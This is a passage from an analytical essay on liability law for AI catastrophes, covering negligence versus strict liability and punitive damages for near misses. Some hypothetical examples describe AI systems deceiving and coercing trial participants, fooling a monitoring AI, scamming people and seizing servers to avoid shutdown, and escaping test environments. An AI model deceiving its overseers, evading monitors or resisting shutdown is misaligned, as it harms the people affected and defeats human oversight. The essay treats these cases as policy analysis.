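Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be the careless act. A developer that releases a model despite a serious risk of unpredictable behavior could be described as releasing too many models or as being careless in deciding what to release, and Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural. Two of the cases Ramakrishnan cites, one American and one English, contain statements that people can be negligent for doing something they cannot make safe enough.

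The American case, *Lance v. Wyeth*, concerned Catherine Lance, who took the diet drug Redux for several months in 1997 and died in 2004 of a lung condition that the lawsuit blamed on the drug. The suit claimed that Wyeth, the manufacturer, should not have put Redux on the market and should have withdrawn it sooner. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let the claim go forward by a vote of 4 to 2, as The Legal Intelligencer's *Drugmakers May Face Liability For Design Defects in Pa. Court* reported. The court described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum from warning about a drug, to warning more strongly, to not selling it.

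Bexis (2014), a lawyer who blogs in defense of drug companies, notes that the court did not strictly require proof of a safer alternative design. This supports Ramakrishnan against Weil's objection that victims of emergent behavior cannot point to anything safer the developer should have done.

But the holding covers a drug "so dangerous that it should not be taken by anyone", as quoted in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Owens v. Wyeth* (2014), and it applies only if the company knew or had reason to know of the danger. A frontier model that helps millions of people and has a small chance of causing a disaster is different. Victims could still argue that its risks outweighed its benefits, but *Lance* would not help them much if the benefits were large.

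In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a passer-by. Lord Reid wrote that if cricket cannot be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". According to Casebriefs, Lord Reid would have courts consider how likely an injury is and how serious it would be, but not how hard it is to prevent. On that view, a developer could not excuse a dangerous release by showing that nobody knew how to make the model safer. Because seriousness counts, even a small chance of mass death might be unacceptable.

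However, the cricket club won because the chance of hitting anyone was very small, so Lord Reid's remark did not decide the case. Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021) reports that England's High Court reaffirmed the decision in November 2020. The judges in both *Lance* and *Bolton* found no one negligent for going ahead with something useful that stayed dangerous despite reasonable care.

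Ramakrishnan is more persuasive about what juries would do. California's standard instructions tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and do not mention care levels or activity levels. Judges do keep some claims from juries, and few would let a jury award damages because a truck driver took a longer, prettier route to the grocery store, even though the detour put pedestrians at extra risk. Ramakrishnan's explanation is that people accept the ordinary risks of driving but not the release of a model that might do something terrible. A developer that told jurors it could not have predicted or prevented its model's behavior would risk punitive damages.

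Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defense. OpenAI, for example, responded to a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager named Adam Raine by saying that it had tested its model thoroughly and built in safeguards. This is weak evidence about catastrophes, because developers already knew that chatbots might mishandle conversations about suicide. A careful developer would give the same answer after a disaster that nobody had foreseen. If the jury believed the developer, the victims would have to show that releasing the model was unreasonable even with those safeguards.

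That would mean weighing all the model's benefits against all its risks, which is much harder than judging one safeguard. Ramakrishnan answers that courts regularly decide whether a product is too dangerous to sell, however complex the science. So Weil goes too far in saying that negligence cannot cover this kind of harm, but victims would have to prove that the release was unreasonable. A strictly liable developer would pay even if the release was reasonable, so it would have to weigh the remaining risk before releasing the model.

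### Developers that could not pay

Shavell's argument works only if the injurer can pay. Economists, including Shavell, have long recognized that strict liability can produce less care than negligence when the harm would bankrupt the defendant. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer all its assets, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it had been careful, and would then keep its assets.

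Ramakrishnan also gives an example in which a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes, each with a price. The developer can pay at most $5 billion after a catastrophe, so its expected payment is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payment under strict liability | Developer's total expected cost | Society's total expected cost |
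|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer stops at the basic regime, where its total expected cost is $60 million. Moving to the advanced regime would prevent $1 billion of expected harm but would cost the developer another $40 million and save it only $25 million.

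Under negligence, the outcome depends on which regime the court requires. If the court requires the advanced regime, a developer that adopts it owes nothing after a catastrophe, so its total cost is $50 million. The basic regime still costs $60 million, because a developer that stops there is negligent and has to pay damages. The developer therefore chooses the advanced regime, as Ramakrishnan predicts.

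If the court instead requires the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability. It would do better to be negligent and keep the basic regime, at an expected cost of $60 million, which is the same regime it would choose under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes. On these figures, that is wrong for the comprehensive regime. The developer's expected loss is only $100 million even with no safety measures, so the threat of losing its assets can't justify spending $200 million on it.

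Under negligence, Learned Hand's test would require the comprehensive regime, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. But if a court applied the test correctly, this developer would adopt only the basic regime. It would adopt the advanced one if the court mistakenly set a lower standard.

Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the incentive depends on how closely courts' standards track reductions in risk. If juries are unpredictable, the developer cannot be sure that the advanced regime will protect it from liability. A developer certain to be liable under the basic regime would choose the advanced one only if that gave it more than a 60% chance of avoiding liability. The incentive is weaker still if a negligent developer has to pay only for the half of catastrophes that the advanced regime would have prevented. The basic regime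 would then cost $35 million in total, and the developer would stay with it.

With the other figures unchanged, a strictly liable developer with more than $8 billion to lose would choose the advanced regime, and one with more than $37.5 billion to lose would choose the comprehensive regime. Negligence lowers those thresholds to $4 billion and $30 billion, if the court requires the regime in question. Insolvency is therefore a serious problem for strict liability, but only a modest reason to prefer negligence. Weil would deal with it through compulsory insurance and through punitive damages in smaller cases.

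Ramakrishnan also expects negligence to give cautious people inside the company more influence. A general counsel could tell executives that following the best safety practices offers some protection from ruin. The general counsel can't make that argument under strict liability, so businesspeople and programmers who worry less about risk may make more of the decisions. This is plausible for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company anyway. For smaller harms, the general counsel could still argue that the company will pay for every accident it fails to prevent.

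### Letting juries infer negligence from what a model did

Under negligence, a careless developer may escape liability because nobody outside the company can prove it was careless. The Future of Life Institute argues that proving negligence is an impossible burden when decisions about design, training and safety are made inside a few companies' laboratories. Ramakrishnan adds that victims may have trouble finding expert witnesses. Many of the outside experts who test frontier models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to study new models.

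Ramakrishnan's solution is a malfunction doctrine within negligence law. If a plaintiff showed that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the judge would let the case reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. Jurors could infer carelessness from the model's behavior but would not have to, and the developer could present evidence that it took reasonable care. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

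Courts already allow a similar inference under *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that applies to accidents of a kind that ordinarily result from negligence. Many states also have a malfunction doctrine for defective products.

Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction, and courts could use both. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts like a person and does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation held by its users or by outsiders. A model that escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's computers would probably meet both definitions, while a medical chatbot that suggested a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would probably meet neither.

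The more often juries infer carelessness after a harm, the more closely this would resemble strict liability. The model in the earlier example carries $7 million of expected harm after reasonable care and would earn its developer $3 million after the cost of the safeguard. If juries infer carelessness in cases that account for 80% of the harm, the developer expects to pay $5.6 million and holds the model back, as it would under strict liability. If those cases account for only 40%, it expects to pay $2.8 million and releases the model.

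The inference is least reliable in the cases that worry Weil. Ramakrishnan justifies it by arguing that egregious behavior by a model strongly suggests the developer either missed a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway. If the behavior was unpredictable, the developer may have done neither. Jurors who followed their instructions would then find for the developer, unless they thought the release itself was unreasonable. So the malfunction doctrine would help victims when a developer's carelessness is hidden, but less when the developer was careful.

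It would also help less with misuse. If a terrorist strips out a model's safeguards and uses it to help design a weapon, the model is doing what its user wants, so a court might not call that a malfunction.

Ramakrishnan argues that the doctrine would still encourage care against ruinous harm better than strict liability would, because a careful developer would keep a small chance of persuading the jury. But in the $5 billion example, a small chance would not be enough, because the developer will pay for the advanced regime only if its chance of persuading the jury is above 60%.

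### What plaintiffs find when they have to prove fault

Making plaintiffs prove fault has a public benefit, because their lawyers have to investigate the company's safety procedures, its internal debates and the risks it chose to accept. The legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira have defended negligence on this ground, and Ramakrishnan considers how their argument applies to AI. Publicity about what the lawyers find can hurt the company's reputation, and several studies have found that reputational harm deters companies more than damages do. Publicity can also prompt regulators to act. Research on the car industry, for example, has found that private lawsuits helped to start recalls.

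The lawsuit over Raine's death shows what such an investigation might uncover. It alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google's Gemini by one day. According to the complaint, this compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and Altman overruled employees who wanted more time. No court has found these allegations to be true. If the case settles, as *Garcia* did, a jury may never examine them.

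Ramakrishnan thinks this argument has force but would still let plaintiffs rely on a malfunction. Someone with a good claim should not have to pay for a longer lawsuit to inform the public. Many plaintiffs will also look for fault even when they do not need it, because when a company has behaved badly, juries can award punitive damages and tend to award more for pain and suffering. They would do the same under strict liability, so the argument favors negligence only slightly.

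Under Weil's proposal, punitive damages would depend on how likely the failure was to have caused a catastrophe, so plaintiffs' lawyers would also look for the company's own estimates of that risk, if it had made any.

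## Punitive damages for catastrophes that did not happen

Juries usually award punitive damages because they disapprove of what the defendant did. Economists focus more on defendants who escape payment. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the defendant had a good chance of never having to pay. Under the usual rule, total damages equal the harm divided by the chance of paying, so a company successfully sued by only one victim in four should pay that victim four times the harm.

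This calculation does not depend on how badly the company behaved. Calandrillo (2012) concludes that courts have no good reason to require intentional or morally reprehensible conduct before awarding punitive damages. Weil agrees, but he told Filan not to expect judges to change the rule, since they had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, who are far more prestigious than he is. Many people think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, and on that view it makes little sense to impose them on a careful company.

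Economists also disagree about how often the multiplier is needed. *Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that it almost never is, because smaller awards can often deter just as well. Shavell's blasting company shows how this can happen under negligence, where building a $1,000 barrier frees the company from $20,000 of expected damages. If only one victim in four could collect, the barrier would still save it $5,000, so it would build the barrier without any multiplier. But a strictly liable company would pay for only a quarter of the $15,000 of harm that remains after the barrier is built, so it would blast too much.

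The multiplier doesn't work for the worst catastrophes. It raises damages in the cases where the defendant pays, and after human extinction there would be no such cases. After a $200 billion catastrophe, Ramakrishnan's developer would still have only its $5 billion, so multiplying the damages by four would not increase the amount it could pay.

### Charging the risk to near misses

Weil would instead collect the money after a smaller accident caused by the same kind of failure. In the main example, a company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system struggles to recruit people honestly. Instead of telling its human supervisors, it deceives or coerces people into taking part. It also fools a weaker but more trusted AI system that is supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue.

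Weil thinks the company got lucky. Its system was willing to deceive people, but revealed this over a single drug trial. Perhaps it had narrow goals or did not plan far ahead. The company could not have been confident of that when it deployed the system, so the deployment also risked something much worse.

Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and that the jury finds the company took a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. Criminal law has a rough parallel, which Weil mentioned to Filan. Someone who attacks a person intending to kill them gets a longer sentence than someone who only meant to beat them up, even if the victim survives.

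The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed something similar in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. ("Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that nobody can stop it.) Hanson reasons that a disaster of this kind requires many unusual things to happen together, so there should be many more near misses, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. Hanson's formula for the total damages is:

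D = (M + H) × Fᵏ

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose M and F. The exponent k is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the system improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole property. With M at $10 million and F at 3, an accident that did $10 million of harm would cost the owner $540 million if three conditions contributed, and about $131 billion if all eight did.

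According to Weil, Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would limit that discretion much, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. A jury would have to decide, for example, whether a model that wrote some of its successor's code had improved itself. Weil also sees no good reason to give every condition the same weight.

### Weil's formula

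Weil's own formula starts from the size of the risk and divides the charge among the people who were actually hurt. It appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post from 2024:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, judged at the time the developer trained or released the model.
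- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total expected compensable harm from the developer's conduct.
- EP is an elasticity. It measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when the developer reduces the risk of the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

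Suppose releasing a model carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and the court valued each life at $10 million. Everyone's death would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and N is a millionth of that, or $80 billion.

The model injures two groups of people before the developer withdraws it. People it tricked into a drug trial lose $30 million, and patients whose doses it miscalculated lose $20 million. Preventing the deception would reduce the risk of extinction a lot, so its elasticity is 0.8. Preventing the arithmetic mistakes would reduce it less, so the elasticity for those is 0.2. The average, weighted by loss, is 0.56. The first group suffered 0.6 of the losses, so it receives $80 billion × 0.6 × 0.8/0.56, or about $68.6 billion. The second group receives about $11.4 billion.

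These awards add up to N only because the average is weighted by loss. A simple average of 0.5 would give the groups $76.8 billion and $12.8 billion, which together exceed N by $9.6 billion.

The patients and trial participants would become extremely rich. But deterrence requires only that the developer pay, and Weil suggests that some of the punitive damages could go to someone other than the plaintiffs. A total award 1,600 times the compensation would also run into constitutional limits.

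### Expected harm or actual harm

The formula is ambiguous about CT, and the two meanings can give very different amounts. The post defines CT as *expected* compensable harm, but later says estimating it means working out how much compensable harm the system has "actually done". Weil's $20 million awards in the drug trial follow the second meaning, because he divides the full $2 billion among the people who were hurt, however unlikely the accident was.

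Suppose a model can cause only one kind of near miss, with a 10% chance of happening and $50 million in harm if it does. N is again $80 billion. If CT is the harm expected beforehand, it is $5 million, so CP/CT is 10 and the award is $800 billion. The developer had a 10% chance of owing that sum, so its expected payment was $80 billion, which equals N. The formula therefore works like the standard multiplier, dividing N by the chance of paying.

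If CT is the harm that occurred, CT is $50 million and the award is $80 billion. The developer's expected charge is then only $8 billion, a tenth of N.

| Chance of a near miss | Award if CT is expected harm | Expected charge if the developer can pay in full | Expected charge if it has $100 billion | Award if CT is actual harm | Expected charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion | $80 billion |
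| 50% | $160 billion | $80 billion | $50 billion | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion | $80 billion | $10 billion | $80 billion | $8 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion | $80 billion | $1 billion | $80 billion | $0.8 billion |

Using expected harm better fits Weil's purpose of making developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. It also fits Weil's claim that a developer could not lower its expected punitive damages by reducing only the small accidents, unless it eliminated them. If the developer cut the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5%, the award would double to $1.6 trillion, leaving the expected charge unchanged. If the award were based on actual harm, the same change would halve the expected charge, even if the risk of extinction stayed the same.

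But a developer is much less likely to be able to pay an award based on expected harm. When near misses are unlikely, a company with $100 billion faces almost the same expected charge under the two versions, because it loses nearly everything under either.

Even a near miss that is certain to happen can lead to an award nobody could pay. If each life is valued at $10 million, a company with $1 trillion could pay damages for at most a one-in-80,000 chance of human extinction. Weil accepts that the damages for a near miss would be too large to collect if the chance of catastrophe were as high as 50%.

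In a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, the writer says they first saw Hanson's idea as close to a total ban on the most advanced AI. They later came to prefer it to a ban or a pause, and proposed that the most ambitious labs insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

### Estimating the risk of catastrophe

Juries already estimate compensation, but estimating N would be new to them. Weil suggests using model evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do. For each way the model could cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that it is capable of doing so, and then the chance that it would if capable.

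Suppose evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a model could kill everyone, and a one-in-100,000 chance that it would do so if it could. That adds $40 billion to N. Suppose they also think there is a 10% chance that it could help a terrorist start a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and a 0.4% chance that this would happen if it could. That adds another $40 billion. Evaluators would also look for general warning signs, such as deception, resistance to being shut down and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

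Weil calls the sum a lower bound on N, because the evaluators will have missed some kinds of catastrophe. But the sum is only a lower bound if they did not overestimate the probabilities of the catastrophes they considered, and the smallest probabilities are very hard to check. A tester who ran 3 million independent trials without a failure could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a million. But people may use a popular model billions of times, so even a rate that low would not rule out a failure. A deceptive model might also behave better in tests than in use.

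In Weil's proposal, N is the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or released the model, using what the developer knew or should have known. The near miss may help evaluators decide which kinds of catastrophe to examine, but Weil would not let them use it to revise the probabilities.

This rule can greatly change N. Suppose a developer should have thought, before release, that there was a 1% chance its model was deceptive. A deceptive model would have a 50% chance of causing a near miss and a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. An honest model would have a 0.1% chance of causing a near miss and no chance of killing everyone. The overall risk of extinction was therefore one in a million, so N is $80 billion. After a near miss, the chance that the model was deceptive rises to about 83%. A jury that used the 83% figure would put N at about $6.7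 trillion.

The ban on hindsight is essential if CT is expected harm, because the formula already corrects for how rarely near misses happen. But if CT is actual harm, the ban makes the developer's expected charge far too small. A near miss had about a 0.6% chance of happening, so an $80 billion award would mean an expected charge of about $480 million. Using hindsight would raise the expected charge to about $40 billion, which is still only half of N.

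In practice, jurors would find it hard to ignore what they had just learned about the model. Weil told Filan that they could use it to some extent, because how a model fails may show what its developer knew or should have known.

Lawyers for each side would call experts, who might disagree widely. Using the earlier figures, an expert who put the risk of extinction at one in a billion would arrive at $80 million, and one who put it at one in 1,000 would arrive at $80 trillion. Weil thinks juries need only be roughly right on average, since developers respond to the damages they expect. This seems right for a developer that can pay any award. But suppose a developer has $80 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $40 billion or $120 billion. The average award is $80 billion, but the average payment is only $60 billion, because the developer can pay only $80 billion of the larger award.

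Weil also replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury will know more than a regulator because it decides after a particular system has failed. Regulators have to guess earlier and work out which precautions to require. But the ban on hindsight takes away some of the jury's advantage, and regulators may not need such a precise estimate. A $50 million safety test that halves the risk of catastrophe is worth requiring whether the expected harm is $1 billion or $10 billion, but a tenfold error in N makes a punitive award ten times too large or too small.

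### What extinction would cost

American regulatory agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Courts generally award less because, in almost every state, damages exclude the value of the life to the person who died. The estate can usually sue for what the person lost before death, such as wages and hospital bills, and relatives can sue for their own losses from the death.

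Weil points out the absurd result that damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, because nobody would have hospital bills and no relatives would survive to suffer a loss. Weil doubts that a court that accepted the rest of the proposal would reach that result, but Weil would still prefer states to amend their wrongful death statutes to count the value of life to the victim. Courts could also decide on their own that punitive damages need not match the compensation that current law would provide.

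The agencies' figure of $10 million per life is for American lives. A court that used a worldwide average of $1 million would reduce N from $80 billion to $8 billion. But the $80 billion counts only people alive today. Weil included "all future civilization" when describing the harm that developers ignore, and including that would make N vastly larger.

A court would also have to decide which catastrophes count as uninsurable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats it as obvious that no commercial insurer could cover extinction risk, but the limit for smaller disasters is unclear. Weil's article put it at $1 trillion, although Weil understands that current policies reach only about $10 billion, enough to cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million per life. Weil would start with a low limit and let developers raise it by buying more insurance. If a developer bought $100 billion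 of coverage, compensatory damages would deal with harms up to that amount, and only larger harms would count toward N.

### Fixing only the small accidents

An award can improve a developer's behavior even if the developer could never pay it in full. Ramakrishnan's developer with $5 billion had a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and under strict liability alone it stopped at the basic safety regime. Suppose near misses are ten times as likely as catastrophes under every regime, and that the two never happen together. Leaving out the small sums for compensation, the developer's total expected costs are:

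| Safety regime | Chance of a near miss | No punitive damages | Punitive damages, CT as actual harm | Punitive damages, CT as expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $100 million | $900 million | $1.1 billion |
| Basic | 10% | $60 million | $260 million | $560 million |
| Advanced | 5% | $75 million | $125 million | $325 million |
| Comprehensive | 1% | $205 million | $207 million | $255 million |

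If CT is actual harm, the developer now does best with the advanced regime. If CT is expected harm, it chooses the comprehensive regime, which is also best for society. The award after a near miss would then be $20 billion, four times what the developer has, but the threat of losing everything is enough to make it choose that regime.

The result depends on the developer having no cheaper way to prevent near misses. Weil described to Filan the choices a company might face after tests suggest that its new model is misaligned. The company could train away the particular bad behavior, which would be easy but would almost certainly leave the underlying problem. It could also undo some of the training and try again, or wait, at great expense, for a breakthrough in safety research.

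Suppose Ramakrishnan's developer can spend $5 million on a quick fix that prevents 95% of near misses but no catastrophes. It will buy the fix and return to the basic regime, whichever meaning of CT the court uses. Its total expected cost falls to $75 million if CT means actual harm, or $90 million if CT means expected harm. The chance of a catastrophe returns to 1%, the same as without punitive damages. If CT means expected harm, the fix would raise the award for a near miss to $400 billion, but the developer still has only $5 billion to lose.

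Weil acknowledges this danger in comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and uses the elasticities to answer it. Courts should award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If a quick fix would have prevented the accident without making catastrophe less likely, the award should be small.

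The formula does not quite do this, because it divides each elasticity by the average, which shifts the charge from one kind of accident to another without reducing the total. In the example with two groups of victims, elasticities of 0.08 and 0.02 would produce the same awards as 0.8 and 0.2. If a model can cause only one kind of accident, that accident's elasticity equals the average, so the two cancel out.

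A court could instead multiply N by the elasticity. The award for an accident with an elasticity of 0.1 would then fall from $80 billion to $8 billion. But the developer would not pay for the other $72 billion of risk, and it would pay least when small accidents were easiest to hide. Weil's reply works best when a model can cause several kinds of small accident and at least one is hard to prevent without fixing the underlying problem.

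The elasticity also depends on which precaution the court considers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could have trained them to leave Hugging Face alone, which would have done almost nothing about larger risks. Isolating its test computers better could also have stopped a more dangerous model from escaping. The same break-in could therefore have an elasticity near 0 or near 1. A court applying Weil's cost-effectiveness test would choose one precaution, but it might well choose training the models to leave Hugging Face alone.

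Weil sees no strong reason to expect that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents will leave the risk of catastrophe in place, but says other policies may be needed if they do. How often they do probably depends on the danger. Better protection against hackers could prevent both small and large thefts of a model's weights, but training a model not to get caught lying might only make it better at lying.

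### When near misses are rare

Weil concedes that the proposal also fails if developers don't expect near misses. If a near miss has only a 1% chance, the developer with $100 billion in the earlier example faces an expected charge of at most $1 billion, although the expected harm from the catastrophe is $80 billion. A developer and its insurer could reasonably decide to take that risk.

Filan worried that very capable systems might either work well or do something terrible and get away with it. A system that could deceive everyone would have little reason to reveal itself over a drug trial, so the most dangerous models might lead to the fewest lawsuits.

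Weil thinks some dangerous systems would still reveal themselves. A system might care so much about its drug trial that it did not mind getting caught afterward. Another might try to take control too early because waiting would risk its developer changing its goals. That system might scam people to raise money and take over the server it runs on before anyone could shut it down. Weil suggests that even if one system produced no near miss, a slightly different one might, so its developer would still have some reason to worry.

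Hanson's argument that disasters require many unusual conditions gives some further reason to expect near misses. But the conditions are unlikely to be independent. For example, a system clever enough to hide its plans is probably also better at resisting its owners.

The proposal can work even if no near misses happen. If a statute made the rule clear in advance, developers that expected near misses would take precautions to avoid them, and in the ideal case no company would have to pay. Filan replied that ten cases would be much better than one, because some victims may not sue and a single jury's verdict is unpredictable. Weil agreed that a few would help, but acknowledged that this might sound callous about the people who would be hurt. The victims would also have to prove that the AI system caused their injuries, so some genuine near misses would lead to no award.

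It is hard to say how common near misses would be. The containment failures that four organizations disclosed in the summer of 2026 suggest that current models sometimes fail in visible and fairly harmless ways, but they provide little evidence about models capable enough to conceal what they are doing. Weil told Filan that if some catastrophes are unlikely to come with any warning, other policies will have to address them. Weil supports compulsory liability insurance, for example, which would make developers pay for some of the risk before they trained or released a model, whether or not they expected a near miss.

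## Legal limits on such awards, and insurance as an alternative

Under current law, an American jury could not award $80 billion for a near miss, even if it accepted every estimate behind the figure. States that allow punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness. Weil told Filan that recklessness is something like gross negligence, meaning conduct that even an ordinarily careless person would avoid. A developer whose managers dismissed a grave warning from their own testers might meet that standard, but Weil would make careful developers pay punitive damages too.

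In many states, judges made the rule that carelessness alone does not justify punitive damages, and they could drop it. However, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that they could not drop it for AI alone, so careless drivers and surgeons would also face punitive damages. A legislature could write a rule that covers only AI, but awards under it would still have to satisfy the U.S. Constitution.

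### Four Supreme Court cases

The Due Process Clause forbids a "grossly excessive" punishment. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down punitive damages on that ground for the first time in decades. Ira Gore paid about $40,000 for a new BMW and later learned that the company had repainted it without telling him. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court cut to $2 million. The Supreme Court held that $2 million was still grossly excessive because BMW had no fair notice that it might face so severe a penalty.

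The Court told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct, which in Alabama were at most $2,000. It also held that Alabama could not punish BMW for sales in other states that were lawful there, or use punitive damages to impose its policies on the whole country.

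In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court came close to setting a numerical limit on punitive damages. After Curtis Campbell caused a crash that killed one driver and disabled another, State Farm, his insurer, turned down offers to settle for $50,000, assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe, and lost at trial. The Utah courts eventually approved awards against State Farm of $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court overturned the punitive award, saying that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process. It added that when the compensation is substantial, an equal amount may be the most the Constitution allows.

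Utah's highest court had relied partly on testimony that State Farm would face punishment in at most one case in 50,000. An economist would see such low odds as a reason for a large multiplier, but the Supreme Court thought they had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Weil's proposal also tries to make up for payments the defendant will escape, so this part of the decision counts against it. The Court left some room for higher multiples when an injury is hard to detect.

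In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow won about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, according to Justia. The Supreme Court ruled that a state may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring "strangers to the litigation" (quoted by FindLaw). One reason, JD Supra explains, was that the company cannot defend itself against people who are not in court, for example by showing that another smoker knew the danger.

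The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* by 5 to 4, and it drew a fine distinction. Jurors may consider the danger to other people when they judge how reprehensible the conduct was, but may not punish the company directly for harming them. *Philip Morris USA v. Williams: A Confusing Distinction* calls this arguably contradictory. Oregon's highest court later upheld the full award on a procedural ground, and in 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court let it stand without ruling on its size. An award of nearly 100 times the compensation can therefore survive, though Philip Morris's deception of its customers helped in this case.

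*Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) arose after the tanker Exxon Valdez, whose captain had been drinking, ran aground off Alaska in 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, an appeals court halved that, and the Supreme Court reduced it to about $507 million, equal to the compensation. The Court applied federal maritime law rather than the Constitution, so the ruling does not bind state courts in ordinary injury cases, and Congress could change it. But the Court mainly wanted companies to be able to predict penalties, and they could hardly predict a jury's estimate of the risk of extinction.

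### An $80 billion award for a $50 million loss

The $80 billion award was for a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. It is 1,600 times the compensation, more than three times the ratio the Court called "breathtaking" in *Gore*.

Many states have their own caps on punitive damages. Florida usually limits them to three times the compensatory damages, Virginia allows no more than $350,000 per lawsuit, and Nebraska does not allow punitive damages at all. California and New York have no general cap.

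| Limit | Largest punitive award for a $50 million loss | Share of the $80 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times the compensation | $450 million | 0.56% |
| Four times | $200 million | 0.25% |
| Three times (Florida's usual cap) | $150 million | 0.19% |
| Equal to the compensation | $50 million | 0.06% |
| Virginia's cap | $350,000 | 0.0004% |

Weil's proposal has its best chance under these cases if the Court counts potential harm. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) is the closest thing to a precedent for charging a company for harm that never happened. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss because TXO's scheme would have cost its victims millions in royalties if it had worked.

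But the Court means potential harm to the plaintiff. Suppose the $50 million loss fell on 500 people. If the model had killed everyone, these 500 would have died too, a loss of $5 billion at $10 million per life. The $80 billion award is only 16 times that. However, TXO meant its scheme to succeed, while extinction had a one-in-a-million chance, so the expected loss to these 500 people was only $5,000. Practically all of the award is for the risk to other people. Weil could reply that *Williams* was about people whom smoking had injured, not people who were merely at risk. But the Court seems unlikely to forbid punishment for injuring strangers and allow it for endangering them.

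*Gore* also makes it hard for a single state to charge for a worldwide risk. If a California court counted only the danger to California's 39 million residents, the expected harm would be $390 million. That is 7.8 times the compensation, which keeps the ratio within single digits, but nearly all of it would be for risk to people outside the lawsuit. Congress could count the danger to the whole country, which would raise the figure to about $3.4 billion.

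An award within the usual limits might still lead a developer to take more care. Ramakrishnan's developer with $5 billion adopted only the basic safety regime when it faced strict liability alone. If each near miss does $50 million of harm, and near misses remain ten times as likely as catastrophes, a punitive award of $450 million, or nine times the compensation, would bring the developer's total expected cost to $105 million under the basic regime and $97.5 million under the advanced one. It would therefore choose the advanced regime. It would do so only if it expected an award of more than six times the compensation, so at four times it would stay with the basic regime.

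### What a statute could change

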